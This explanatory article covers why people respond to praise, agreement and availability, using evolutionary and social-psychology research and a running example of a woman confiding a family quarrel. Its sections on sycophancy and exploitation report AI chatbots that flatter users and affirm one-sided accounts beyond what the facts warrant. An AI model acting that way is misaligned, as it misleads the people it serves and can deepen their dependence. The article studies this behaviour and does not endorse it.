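# Why people respond to approval, agreement and availability, and how chatbots and other social systems can exploit it

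## What are approval, agreement and availability?

Approval, agreement and availability are three kinds of attention that people seek from one another. Approval is any sign that another party values a person or what the person did, such as praise, validation of a feeling or a "like" under a photograph. Agreement means endorsing a person's opinions, decisions or account of events. Availability means being ready to answer whenever a person wants attention. Since the mid-twentieth century, social psychologists have studied how people respond to praise and agreement, and researchers on infancy and close relationships have studied how people respond to availability. Chatbots now supply all three at any hour, often for free.

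Each of the three is a social cue: an observable sign from which people infer that someone likes them, sides with them or will help them. The inference can be wrong. Cue validity is the measure of how well a cue predicts the attitude or help it seems to promise. A compliment from a manager who seldom gives one has high validity, while the same words from a salesperson on commission have little. (A cue promises nothing literally, of course. The word stands for what a person would reasonably infer from it.)

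### One quarrel, three listeners

Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her sister Helen. After their mother moved into a care home, Helen sold their mother's piano without asking anyone. Ruth sent an angry message to the whole family, and Helen has not spoken to her since.

Ruth first tells a close friend who knows both sisters. The friend says that Ruth has been a devoted daughter, but that the message was unfair because Helen has been paying the care home's bills. After twenty minutes the friend has to put her children to bed. The next day Ruth tells a colleague who wants her to take his shifts over Christmas. He praises her patience, agrees that Helen behaved appallingly and keeps listening until she accepts the shifts. At two the following morning Ruth types the story into a chatbot, leaving out that Helen pays the bills. With only Ruth's account to go on, the chatbot replies within seconds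 that her anger is completely understandable and that she was standing up for herself by sending the message. She can get another reply at three o'clock if she wants one.

The friend approves of Ruth but disagrees with her. A brother could agree with Ruth that Helen was wrong about the piano, yet regard Ruth as a troublemaker and never pick up the phone. A bank's night-time helpline is available to Ruth but offers her neither approval nor agreement.

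Psychologists also use the term responsiveness for a person's impression that another party understands, values and cares for them. Approval, agreement and availability contribute to that impression but do not fully determine it. Ruth may feel better understood after twenty minutes with a friend who remembers last year's quarrel than after a whole night of prompt replies.

### How a response works and why it evolved

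Ruth feels better when her colleague takes her side. His words may calm her, protect her good opinion of herself or make her like him. Biologists call these proximate explanations, because they describe how the reaction happens in her mind. Ultimate explanations concern why people react this way at all, and whether the reaction helped their ancestors survive and raise children. Both kinds of explanation can be true at once. People can eat because they are hungry without thinking about survival, and Ruth can enjoy hearing that she was right without thinking about allies.

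Two mechanisms matter especially for availability. The attachment system motivates people to seek closeness to a protective figure when they are distressed, as Ruth does when she looks for someone to talk to at two in the morning. The caregiving system makes people comfort someone who seems distressed or vulnerable, and it leads the friend to listen. Both terms describe behavior and come with theories about its causes.

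Separating the questions also clarifies what each piece of evidence can show. An experiment in which people warm to a flatterer shows that praise has an effect, and perhaps how, but it doesn't answer the evolutionary question. A plausible evolutionary explanation doesn't establish that a chatbot triggers the same response. Some writers argue that chatbots do trigger it through evolutionary mismatch, in which a response that was useful in past environments works badly in a new one. The usual example is a taste for sugar where sweet food is easy to get.

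### Ingratiation and flattery

People used these cues to influence one another long before computers existed. The standard treatment is the social psychologist Edward E. Jones's 1964 book *Ingratiation*, which defines ingratiation as "strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" into finding one's own qualities attractive. Ingratiation is illicit, unlike ordinary friendliness, because the ingratiator has a purpose that the other person has not agreed to and would probably not welcome.

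Praise is the best known of Jones's tactics. The ingratiator exaggerates a person's good qualities and ignores the bad ones. Jones thought that compliments work best where people doubt themselves, and that an ingratiator can disguise the tactic by first mentioning a fault the target already knows they have. Ruth's colleague might concede that Ruth has a temper and then tell her she is fair-minded, which she has been worrying about.

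With conformity of opinion, the ingratiator adopts the target's views. This can range from nodding along to imitating the person's whole manner. Jones expected agreement to be more effective when it looks like a change of mind, because the target then thinks her opinion influenced the ingratiator. The third main tactic is doing favours, which relies on people liking those who do nice things for them. Jones also listed self-presentation, in which the ingratiator displays qualities the target is likely to admire.

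On Jones's list, praise is a form of approval and conformity is a form of agreement. The closest item to availability is a favour, but availability is the prospect of help rather than help already given.

Flattery is praise given to gain favour, whether or not the person deserves it. The colleague may sincerely believe that Ruth is patient, but he is still flattering her if he says so for the sake of his Christmas. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates flattery from deception because a flatterer can rely entirely on partial truths, playing up some and leaving out others. The paper also contrasts flattery and ingratiation with empathy, which aims at understanding the other person. Either can look much like empathy to Ruth, who cannot see her colleague's reasons.

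### Language models, assistants and companions

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that a company has trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. This further training usually includes preference training, which shifts the model toward answers that people rate higher. A companion chatbot is a product that a company builds for an ongoing emotional relationship with the user, and it often has a name and a personality.

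Whether a system is an assistant or a companion depends partly on how people use it. In a May 2026 survey, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had social or emotional interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, which are all general assistants. Of those users, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, so about one in seven online adults might do what Ruth did. Among the same users, 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person and 36% that it cares about their well-being, so many report something like responsiveness.

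*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots at all, one in ten used them for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five said they got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The Elon figure is higher, probably in large part because its category also covers social and personal uses and its sample left out people who are not online.

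Shares of conversations are even lower, because people also use assistants for many other things. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of a sample of conversations with its assistant, Claude, and that 12% of those conversations concerned relationships. The sample covers only Claude users, who do not represent the public.

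### Sycophancy

Sycophancy in an AI system means agreeing with or praising users more than the facts or the situation warrant. The two behaviours can occur separately, as agreement and approval can among people. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who writes that 18 − 12 = 5. In the paper's terms, a model that repeats the wrong answer shows sycophantic agreement, and a model that tells the user "You are fantastic" shows sycophantic praise. A single reply can do both, or it can correct the answer and still praise the user excessively.

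Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and distinguished sycophancy toward a user's positions from sycophancy toward the user as a person. The largest group, 44 papers, studied the form that is easiest to measure, in which a model contradicts a correct answer to fit the user's error. Only 12 covered open praise. Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while merely deferential language averaged 0.21, close to neutral.

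SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which tests responses to requests for personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic. A claim that a model is "less sycophantic" therefore means little unless readers know which behaviour the developers measured.

The phrase "beyond what the situation warrants" needs some care too. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, treat praise as a positive evaluation of a user's qualities, performance or work, and calculate the excess like this:

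excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

A contribution warrants more praise the better it is relative to what one would expect of that user. Praise for adding 5 and 5 suits a small child but would be absurd for a professor of mathematics. People outside the laboratory can recognise excessive praise, but they can reasonably disagree about particular cases. When two teachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, judged whether replies contained excessive praise, their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

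Social sycophancy can occur in cases like Ruth's quarrel, which have no correct answer to check a reply against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a model's excessive general affirmation of users themselves, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. A model can affirm a user this way without agreeing with anything the user has claimed. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", which contradicts and flatters the user at the same time.

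*ELEPHANT* ties the idea to the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the value people derive from their self-image. A reply can preserve face actively, by affirming that self-image, or passively, by avoiding whatever would challenge it. In Ruth's case, the chatbot could affirm her self-image by calling her message brave, or avoid challenging it by never asking what Helen had been doing for their mother.

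*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts politeness, warmth, genuine agreement and appropriate empathy as sycophancy only when supporting the user comes at the expense of independent judgement or needed correction. For example, if Helen had no right to sell the piano, a chatbot can agree with Ruth about that without being sycophantic.

The colleague and the chatbot differ mainly in motive. The colleague wants Christmas off. According to Du and colleagues, a chatbot's sycophancy emerges from training data, the goals developers optimise and design choices, and can arise without anyone intending it. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word because a sycophant ordinarily seeks an advantage, and a language model has no interests to advance. The objection is fair for everyday usage, but most researchers, including Ye and colleagues, now use "sycophancy" for a pattern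 in a model's output, regardless of intent, because they usually cannot observe intent.

The colleague and the chatbot differ in their circumstances as well as their motives. Other people at work may overhear the colleague and roll their eyes, but nobody overhears the chatbot. Ruth also knows roughly what the colleague stands to gain from her.

### Exploitation

As a working definition, exploiting someone means giving them a social cue and gaining from their response, while leaving them worse off and without what the cue led them to expect.

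The colleague clearly meets the definition. He uses praise and agreement to get Christmas off, and Ruth gives up her own holiday for a loyalty that ends when the rota goes up. The friend gains something too, since Ruth will listen to her troubles in turn. But the friend's affection is real and she will be there next month, so Ruth gets what the cues led her to expect. A stranger on a train who tells Ruth she was right and gets off at the next stop may have misled her, but he has gained nothing by it.

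The definition leaves out intention because a company can profit from product behavior that nobody planned, for example through subscriptions or time spent in an app. Whether a chatbot exploits Ruth depends on who gains from her two o'clock conversation and what she loses by it, and sycophancy alone is not enough to establish either.

### Reading the effect sizes

Studies of these responses commonly report one of two numbers. Cohen's *d* compares the averages of two groups:

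*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Suppose people who were praised rate a partner's likeability at 7 out of 10 on average, people who weren't praised give a 6, and the standard deviation is 2. Then *d* is 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the praised group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if praise had no effect.

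The correlation coefficient *r* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises, exactly along a line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together, exactly along a line). If *r* between shared opinions and liking were 0.3, about 60% of people who shared more opinions than average with someone would also like that person more than average.

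The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and using the same labels for an *r* of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. For two groups of equal size, *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), so a *d* of 0.5 equals an *r* of about 0.24. Cohen's labels are conventions. A small effect can be important if it affects millions of people every day, while a large effect on a rating scale may not change anyone's behavior. A correlation also doesn't establish a cause, since people may like those who agree with them or come to agree with those they like.

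## Why would people have evolved to respond to them?

Because nobody can run experiments on Ruth's distant ancestors, researchers work out what a response would be like if it had evolved to do a particular job, then check whether people's responses match. Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, use the eye as their example. It has a lens, an adjustable pupil and muscles that move it in step with the other eye. It is very unlikely that so many parts suited to seeing came together by chance. An evolutionary hypothesis about praise or agreement needs similar support, so it should predict details of the response that other explanations would not.

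### Approval as a gauge of acceptance

Most evolutionary accounts of approval begin with the need to belong. In a 1995 review, the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued that people have this need, a basic drive to form and keep at least a few lasting relationships with people who care about them. Early humans depended on their groups for food and protection, so someone without a group was less likely to survive and raise children. Baumeister and Leary expected the drive to work somewhat like hunger. People with enough close relationships should look for new ones less eagerly, and a new relationship should partly make up for a lost one.

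A need to belong would be of little use to people who couldn't tell how well they were meeting it. In *Making Sense of Self-Esteem* (1999), Leary proposes that self-esteem lets them tell. In his sociometer theory, self-esteem works like a fuel gauge. It drops when a person notices signs that others value the relationship less, and the unpleasant feeling pushes the person to do something about it. On this view, praise feels good because it is a sign of acceptance, and people who seem to be protecting their self-esteem are mostly protecting their place among others.

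If the theory is right, events that other people know about should affect self-esteem more than events that only the person knows about. We would have no reason to expect this if self-esteem were a purely private judgement of oneself. Leary reports that public events do have a much greater effect.

Leary, Ellen Tambor, Sonja Terdal and Deborah Downs tested the theory more directly in a set of studies published in 1995. In one, students came to the laboratory in groups of five, exchanged written information about themselves and named the people they would like to work with. The experimenters then told each student privately that he or she would work either with the group or alone. They told some students that the others' preferences had decided this, and told the rest that a random draw had. Students whom the group had supposedly left out rated themselves less favourably than students it had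 supposedly chosen. Exclusion by random draw made no such difference, so the prospect of working alone cannot explain the result.

In other theories, self-esteem has a different function. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow suggested that it evolved to track dominance, because dominant people received attention and favourable reactions. According to terror management theory, self-esteem protects people from the fear of death. Leary accepts that experiments support parts of that theory, but not the claim that self-esteem specifically defends against anxiety about death.

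A more recent rival, hierometer theory, holds that self-esteem also tracks status. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?*, define status as respect and admiration, and inclusion as liking and acceptance. A person can have one without the other, as when people admire a competitor they don't like. High status brings advantages, but groups often punish people who claim more of it than others will grant. Someone who could sense their own rank could better judge when to claim more status and when to defer. Mahadevan and colleagues also point out that earlier research confused status with acceptance. In another of the 1995 studies, people reacted to imagined events that included dropping out of college and getting into an honour society, which have at least as much to do with status as with acceptance.

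To separate them, Mahadevan and colleagues invented a personality and intelligence test. Students answered 90 questions, waited five seconds while a computer pretended to calculate, and then read how their prospects for status and inclusion compared with those of other young adults. The researchers had assigned the scores at random, near either the 90th or the 35th percentile, and independently of each other. One student might therefore learn that people would admire her but avoid her company. (The researchers did not go below the 30th percentile because a pilot study had shown that students expected to be above average and wouldn't have believed it.)

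Among 104 students, those with high status scores reported self-esteem about 0.6 standard deviations higher than those with low scores. For inclusion, the difference was about 0.5. In a repeat with 259 students, the differences were about 1.0 for status and 0.6 for inclusion. Self-esteem therefore seems to respond to both, and "you're brilliant" and "we love having you around" may affect a listener in different ways.

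These results don't establish that either response evolved. Children learn early that admired and well-liked people get better treatment, and someone who had learned this would react to the fake scores the same way. Evidence from many cultures would help. Mahadevan and colleagues also surveyed 940 people from more than 60 countries and found that status and inclusion each independently predicted self-esteem. But all the respondents were online and knew English, and 59% were in the United States.

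A further problem is that the fake-test experiments compared good news with bad news. They cannot show whether the good news raised self-esteem or the bad news lowered it. In 2009 Blackhart, Nelson and colleagues, in *Rejection Elicits Emotional Reactions but Neither Causes Immediate Distress nor Lowers Self-Esteem*, combined 192 studies of rejection and separated these possibilities where the studies allowed it. They reported effects on a scale that is almost the same as *r* for small values:

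| Comparison in laboratory experiments | Difference in self-esteem |
|---|---|
| Accepted people against rejected people | 0.32 |
| Accepted people against a neutral group | 0.27 |
| Neutral group against rejected people | 0.03 |

Nearly all of the difference came from acceptance. Rejected people felt worse than others, but their average mood was still slightly positive, at 1.6 on a scale from −10 to +10.

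Blackhart and colleagues call this a central challenge to sociometer theory. If self-esteem rises with acceptance but does not fall with rejection, it cannot warn people that they are being rejected. The researchers speculate that people have effective defences against an occasional snub. Rejection by strangers in a laboratory may also matter too little to lower self-esteem, or self-esteem may fall only after people have had time to brood. Outside the laboratory, rejected people do have lower self-esteem (0.29), though low self-esteem may also lead to rejection. Experimental results also varied between research teams, perhaps because they rejected people in different ways and used different comparison groups. Experiments by Baumeister, Jean Twenge and their colleagues averaged −0.05, while those by Leary's team averaged 0.44.

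The challenge to the theory concerns rejection. The same analysis fits the theory fairly well on approval, since even brief acceptance by strangers raised self-esteem, but that estimate comes from only eight comparisons.

### Agreement as a sign of kinship

The reason people care about agreement is less obvious. A colleague agreeing with Ruth about Helen won't bring back the piano. One suggestion is that people's ancestors used shared opinions to recognise relatives.

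The idea comes from kin selection, a theory of the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes people help their relatives can spread even if helping is costly, provided that:

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings, so by this rule evolution favors helping a sister if it benefits her more than twice as much as it harms the helper. People can't see each other's genes, so they have to rely on cues, such as having grown up in the same home or having similar faces. Park and Schaller (2005), in *Does attitude similarity serve as a heuristic cue for kinship?*, proposed that shared attitudes are another. Genes have some influence on many attitudes, so close relatives tend to agree more than strangers do.

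Park and Schaller asked 45 students at a Canadian university for their views on five issues. They then showed the students photographs of two strangers and asked them to imagine that "Elaine" had given the same answers as they had and that "Carol" had answered very differently. The students sorted photographs and words as quickly as they could, using two keys. In one round, Elaine's photographs shared a key with family words such as "sister", and Carol's shared a key with words such as "outsider". In another round, the researchers swapped the words. The students were faster when Elaine's photographs shared a key with the family words, which suggests that they associated her with family.

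They might have done so merely because Elaine and sisters are both pleasant to think about. A second task tested this with words such as "joy" and "hate". Elaine's association with pleasant words was about as strong as her association with family, but the two were only weakly related (*r* = 0.23). Students who said they trusted their gut feelings tended to have a stronger family association (*r* = 0.33), but that trust was barely related to the pleasant association (*r* = 0.05). Park and Schaller concluded that the family association was more than a by-product of liking, but called their findings preliminary.

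They predicted a stronger association for attitudes that genes influence strongly, because agreement on those should be a better clue to kinship. But students who compared highly heritable attitudes with Elaine's showed no stronger association than the others did. The sorting task also contrasted "family" with "stranger", so it can't easily distinguish a relative from any other kind of insider. Pietraszewski, Curry and colleagues (2015), in *Constituents of political cognition*, offer the simpler explanation that people may warm to someone who shares their attitudes because the two could work well together, whether or not they are related.

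### Agreement as a sign of alliance

Ruth may care who agrees with her because she needs to know who will support her. *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2009) argues that people form friendships partly to assemble supporters for future conflicts. In human conflicts, whether over a family's weekend plans or something deadly, the number of people on each side usually matters more than individual strength.

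A simple game shows how this differs from trade. Three players each choose one of the others. If two choose each other, they each get half a point and the third loses a point. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. A trader can deal fairly with two partners at once, but a player in this game cannot help one person without hurting another. A relative who has been good to both Ruth and Helen is in the same position when each sister asks for support.

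From their hypothesis, DeScioli and Kurzban predicted that people would rank their friends, keep the ranking to themselves, and favour friends who rank them highly in return. They tested these predictions with 54 students, 49 people in a Philadelphia park and 182 people online. Each participant divided 100 points among ten close friends according to how close they felt to each one. The students gave their best friend nearly 25 points, compared with the ten an equal split would have given. In all three groups, people spread the points more evenly when they imagined that their friends would see the result.

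The best predictor of a friend's rank was where participants thought they stood in that friend's own ranking. The average correlation was 0.71 among the students, 0.50 in the park and 0.68 online, compared with 0.55, 0.39 and 0.53 for similarity. This link held after the researchers allowed for similarity, benefits received and several other qualities. But they did not change anyone's beliefs about their rank, so people may just assume that the friends they love most feel the same way. The studies are also stronger evidence that people respond to a friend's regard than that they respond to agreement itself.

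Pietraszewski and colleagues studied agreement more directly. If people use shared opinions to work out who is allied with whom, they should notice who shares opinions without trying to, and should then rely less on other clues to alliance. The team argues that race is one of these clues, because ancestral humans would seldom have met people of other races and so are unlikely to have evolved a special tendency to notice race. People may notice it today because it often goes along with who sides with whom. Sex and age mattered for many other reasons throughout human evolution, so people should still notice them even when shared opinions show who is allied.

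In the experiments, 491 undergraduates watched eight people make 24 statements about politics, one at a time. After a minute's distraction, the students were unexpectedly asked to recall who had said what. A student who confused one Republican with another more often than with a Democrat must have sorted the speakers by party. When the speakers expressed no party views, the students sorted them strongly by race, with an effect size of 0.78 on the *r* scale. When each party had both black and white supporters, the effect size for race fell to 0.44 in one version of the experiment and 0.56 in another. The effect sizes for sex and age stayed at 0.80 or above throughout.

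That is the pattern the team predicted, and a general shift of attention towards politics would not easily explain why only race mattered less. But the speakers had party badges or labels as well as opinions, so the experiment does not show that agreement alone would have had this effect. The students were also watching other people agree, rather than hearing someone agree with them. Pietraszewski and colleagues accept that nobody is born knowing what Republicans think about health care. In their account, people are predisposed to look for alliances but learn from experience which signs matter locally, as they would learn the colours that rival gangs wear.

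A friend can also disagree with someone without abandoning them. *Standing on principle* (2026) reports that people excuse disloyalty when someone takes a side out of moral principle, but not when they have other motives. Ruth may forgive her friend for calling the message unfair if she believes the friend really objects to unfairness. She would probably be less forgiving if she thought the friend was hoping for a favour from Helen.

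The main alternative to alliance theory is reciprocal altruism, in which helping evolves because the recipient later returns the help. The two are hard to tell apart, since a good ally and a good trading partner both share things, show up and stay friendly. Dale and Lewis (2026), in *Friendship and the architecture of alliance detection*, argue that further lists of what people value in friends will not settle the matter, and propose testing how people combine cues. Suppose Ruth sees her friend defend her in front of the whole family. If friendship is about alliance, she now has direct evidence of the friend's loyalty, and small favours should no longer affect her view of it much. If friendship is about exchange, the favours should still affect her view. Dale and Lewis do not report a result for this test.

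### Availability and the Banker's Paradox

Reciprocal altruism has particular trouble explaining help in a crisis. A badly injured hunter-gatherer needed help, but she might die, leave the group or never recover enough to return it. On this theory, others had the least reason to help her when she needed it most. Tooby and Cosmides call this the Banker's Paradox, after the old complaint that banks lend only to people who don't need the money. The paradox doesn't arise when help takes little effort and restores the person completely, as when someone holds out a branch to a drowning man. It does arise when someone needs nursing through months of illness, which takes far more effort and may fail.

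People who could avoid desertion in such a crisis would have had a large advantage. One way, according to Tooby and Cosmides, was to become hard to replace. If only one person in the band could find water or speak the neighbours' language, the others had a strong reason to keep her alive. This would explain why people want others to value them as individuals, and why calling someone irreplaceable is high praise. It would also make approval valuable in itself. Someone who would hate to lose Ruth has a reason to keep her alive, which gives Ruth a reason to keep them alive too, so each can become more attached to the other.

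Another way was to choose the right friends in advance. When life is going well, committed and fair-weather friends behave much alike, and people can gain by pretending to be more devoted than they are. Tooby and Cosmides call this friendship mimicry. The most reliable evidence of devotion comes from real trouble, when a person can see how much others will give up to help. Help in a crisis should therefore move people unusually strongly, and improve their opinion of the helper more than the same favour would in good times.

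That prediction fits everyday experience, but Tooby and Cosmides support it with observation rather than an experiment, and they say they know of no experimental studies of the appetite for individuality. There is better evidence for their broader claim that friendship is more than an exchange of favours. DeScioli and Kurzban describe an experiment in which pairs of people worked together for a reward. Strangers usually chose pens of different colours, which let them keep track of who had done what, while friends generally didn't. This result is hard to explain with a simple theory of exchange, but it fits the alliance hypothesis and the Banker's Paradox equally well.

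Availability matters in this account because nobody can be in two places at once. Tooby and Cosmides argue that people have room for only a limited number of close friendships, so time spent with one person is time taken from another. The friend who listened to Ruth for twenty minutes gave up part of her evening. A person who answered the phone at two in the morning would have given up more, and Ruth could reasonably infer more from it. (Attachment theory explains the pull of a dependable figure differently, starting from infants and the adults who look after them.)

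### How much attention can reveal

Cue validity can be put into numbers. The numbers below are only illustrations, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that Ruth has 100 acquaintances, of whom 20 are committed allies. Allies give her sustained attention 80% of the time when she is upset, and the others do so 10% of the time. She can then expect attention from 16 allies and 8 other people:

chance that an attentive person is an ally = 16 / (16 + 8) ≈ 67%

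Before Ruth knew anything about a particular acquaintance, the chance that they were an ally was 20%. Their attention has more than tripled it. Had they stayed away, it would have fallen to about 5%, since only 4 of the 76 people who stay away are allies.

Now suppose that attention becomes so cheap that everyone gives it 80% of the time. Ruth hears from the same 16 allies, but also from 64 other people:

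chance that an attentive person is an ally = 16 / (16 + 64) = 20%

She is back where she started. Her allies are as attentive as before, but the cue has lost all its value because that value depended on other people not giving it. If the others gave attention 40% of the time, the chance would be 33%.

Chatbots don't automatically put Ruth in the second situation, because a chatbot isn't one of her acquaintances and her friend still gives up twenty minutes when she spends them on Ruth. The cue would mislead Ruth if she responded to a chatbot's attention as though it came from someone with limited time. It would also become less useful among people if her acquaintances began using chatbots to write long, thoughtful messages that they would never have written themselves.

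### Why credulity can pay

It would be a mistake to conclude that people should ignore weak cues. Trusting someone is worthwhile on average when:

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × cost

Here *p* is the probability that the person is an ally, the benefit is what Ruth gains by trusting an ally, and the cost is what she loses by trusting anyone else. Suppose, again as an illustration, that *p* is 0.2 and the benefit is 10, so the left side is 2. If misplaced trust costs 1, the right side is 0.8 and Ruth should trust, although she will be wrong four times out of five. If it costs 5, the right side is 4 and she shouldn't. The break-even cost is 2.5. When attention is a good cue and *p* rises to 0.67, she should trust at any cost below 20.

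The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss call this kind of reasoning error management theory. When one mistake is much more harmful than the other, natural selection can favour a bias towards the less harmful one, just as people put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they make toast. Missing a real ally could have been disastrous for a hunter-gatherer, while smiling at a flatterer usually did little harm.

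Other species can take advantage of such a bias. Park and Schaller give the example of reed warblers, which feed the chicks they find in their nests. Those chicks are nearly always their own, but cuckoos lay eggs in warblers' nests and leave the warblers to raise the cuckoo chicks. A warbler that was more selective about which chicks it fed would risk starving its own.

How much a person can lose by trusting also depends on what they do with that trust. Ruth loses almost nothing by enjoying a compliment at two in the morning. But if the compliment persuades her not to apologise to Helen, she could lose much more, and it would no longer be sensible to believe it so readily.

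### Mismatch and supernormal stimuli

Like the taste for sugar, the response to approval might now be a case of evolutionary mismatch. Artificial approval might also be a supernormal stimulus, an artificial stimulus that provokes a stronger response than the natural one. The term comes from the work of the biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues on birds. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, and the researchers found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers tried to sit on an artificial egg far bigger than their own.

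Each of the two ideas can occur without the other, though writers often treat them as one. If Ruth enjoyed a chatbot's praise only half as much as a friend's, it would not be a supernormal stimulus, but receiving it fifty times a day could still crowd out her friends.

Easily produced artificial approval is a case of mismatch only if four conditions hold. The response to approval must have evolved because it helped people, and approval must have been a fairly good sign of acceptance at the time. Artificial approval must set off the same response with no acceptance behind it, and people must be worse off as a result, since a harmless pleasure is not a mismatch. Artificial approval is a supernormal stimulus only if people respond to it more strongly than to ordinary approval because of some exaggerated feature, such as praise without reservations or replies without delay. Only experiments that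 compare artificial approval with human approval can establish that stronger response.

The mismatch argument is harder to make if friendship mimicry is as old as Tooby and Cosmides think. People would then always have had to deal with easy approval from false friends, and some scepticism should have evolved along with the appetite for approval. But that scepticism might not extend to a source of approval that never tires, never needs anything back and talks to each person in private, since such a source would be new.

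Tooby and Cosmides made a mismatch argument long before chatbots existed. Modern life is safe enough that many people rarely find out who would help them in a disaster. They may have plenty of warm acquaintances and still feel lonely because those friendships have never been tested. If so, signs of commitment should be especially attractive today. A chatbot that is always patient might satisfy the craving for a while, but people still wouldn't know whether their friends would help them. Tooby and Cosmides did not test the idea.

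The mismatch explanation assumes that ancestral preferences persist even when they are no longer useful. *The evolutionary reasons behind who we choose as friends* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people may choose same-sex friends partly for traits that would have made them valuable partners in ancestral environments. The usual explanation is that people choose friends who are useful to them now. A preference for traits that no longer matter would fit the mismatch explanation, but many traits that were valuable then, such as kindness, are still useful.

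Learning could produce much the same result as evolutionary mismatch. A child whose praise has always come from people who love her may grow up to feel loved whenever she is praised, even by a machine. But a response that was only learned should weaken as a chatbot's compliments repeatedly lead to nothing, whereas an evolved one might persist, as the taste for sugar does in people who know it damages their teeth.

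## Why does praise work even when it is insincere?

In most experiments, people like someone more after that person has flattered them, even though most people believe they would ignore compliments from someone who wants a favor. Ruth, for example, ought to ignore her colleague's compliments because she knows he wants Christmas off, so they tell her little about what he thinks of her. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* opens with similarly transparent flattery, praising its readers' intellect and offering them a subscription for $9.99 a month. Readers will probably dismiss this praise.

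### How much flattery helps

The psychologist Randall Gordon measured the effect with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation slightly improved people's ratings of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, an article for people who want to earn more so that they can give more away, lists Gordon's averages from 69 studies:

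| Tactic | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 |
| Agreeing with the target's opinions | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation | 0.15 |
| Several tactics, or the ingratiator's own choice | 0.10 |
| Doing favours | 0.05 |

A *d* of 0.31 is modest. It means that someone who has been flattered would rate the other person more favourably than someone who hasn't about 59% of the time. The average for self-presentation combines very different effects, since modesty helped a great deal (0.77) and self-promotion did slight harm (−0.17).

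Flattery was the most effective of the main tactics with superiors, equals and subordinates alike, and by the widest margin with superiors. It usually still worked when the target could see what the flatterer was doing, though less well.

Ingratiation had much larger effects in the laboratory studies than in real workplaces, where its average effect was negative. One explanation is that people who have worked together for years notice when someone suddenly turns charming. In support of this, whether a study took place in a lab or a workplace no longer predicted the result once Gordon allowed for how obvious the ingratiation was. Entrepreneur reported a field study of interns that is also consistent with this explanation. Supervisors liked interns less, and rated their work lower, if the interns had ingratiated themselves without much political skill. Interns who had that skill became better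 liked, but their work ratings did not improve.

Later research on workplaces is more favourable to ingratiators. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) pooled studies of tactics that focus on the other person, such as flattery, agreement and favours. In real workplaces, use of these tactics correlated at 0.25 with job performance ratings. This doesn't show that the tactics raised the ratings, because employees who do well may also find it easier to be pleasant to their managers.

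Both meta-analyses found that it matters who is judging. In the job interviews that Peck and Levashina studied, these tactics correlated with the candidate's rating at 0.21 when the rating came from the interviewer they were aimed at, and at 0.09 when it came from an observer. The two estimates together rest on only twelve results, and their margins of error overlap, so the true gap could be small.

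### Vanity or inattention

In experiments published in 2002, the Dutch social psychologist Roos Vonk tested explanations for why flattery wins over its target more easily than an onlooker who hears the same words. The target might want to believe a compliment because it is about her. Or she might be too busy keeping up the conversation to wonder about the flatterer's motives, while an onlooker has attention to spare.

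Vonk compared students who were flattered with students who saw someone else receive the same flattery. The flattered students liked the flatterer more, and Vonk concluded that their wish to think well of themselves explained this better than a lack of attention did. According to ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, participants generally liked their admirers whether or not they thought the compliments were true. This suggests that flattery can work even on people who have thought about it. But people can doubt a compliment without suspecting the motive behind it, since a friend can exaggerate out of kindness.

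Inattention probably matters too. The marketing researchers Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani reported in 2000 that people playing a customer were less suspicious of a flattering salesperson than people who only watched the sale. Customers also became suspicious when they had an obvious reason to think about the salesperson's motive. On this evidence, Ruth would be more likely to suspect her colleague's motive if he mentioned the Christmas rota before he praised her patience.

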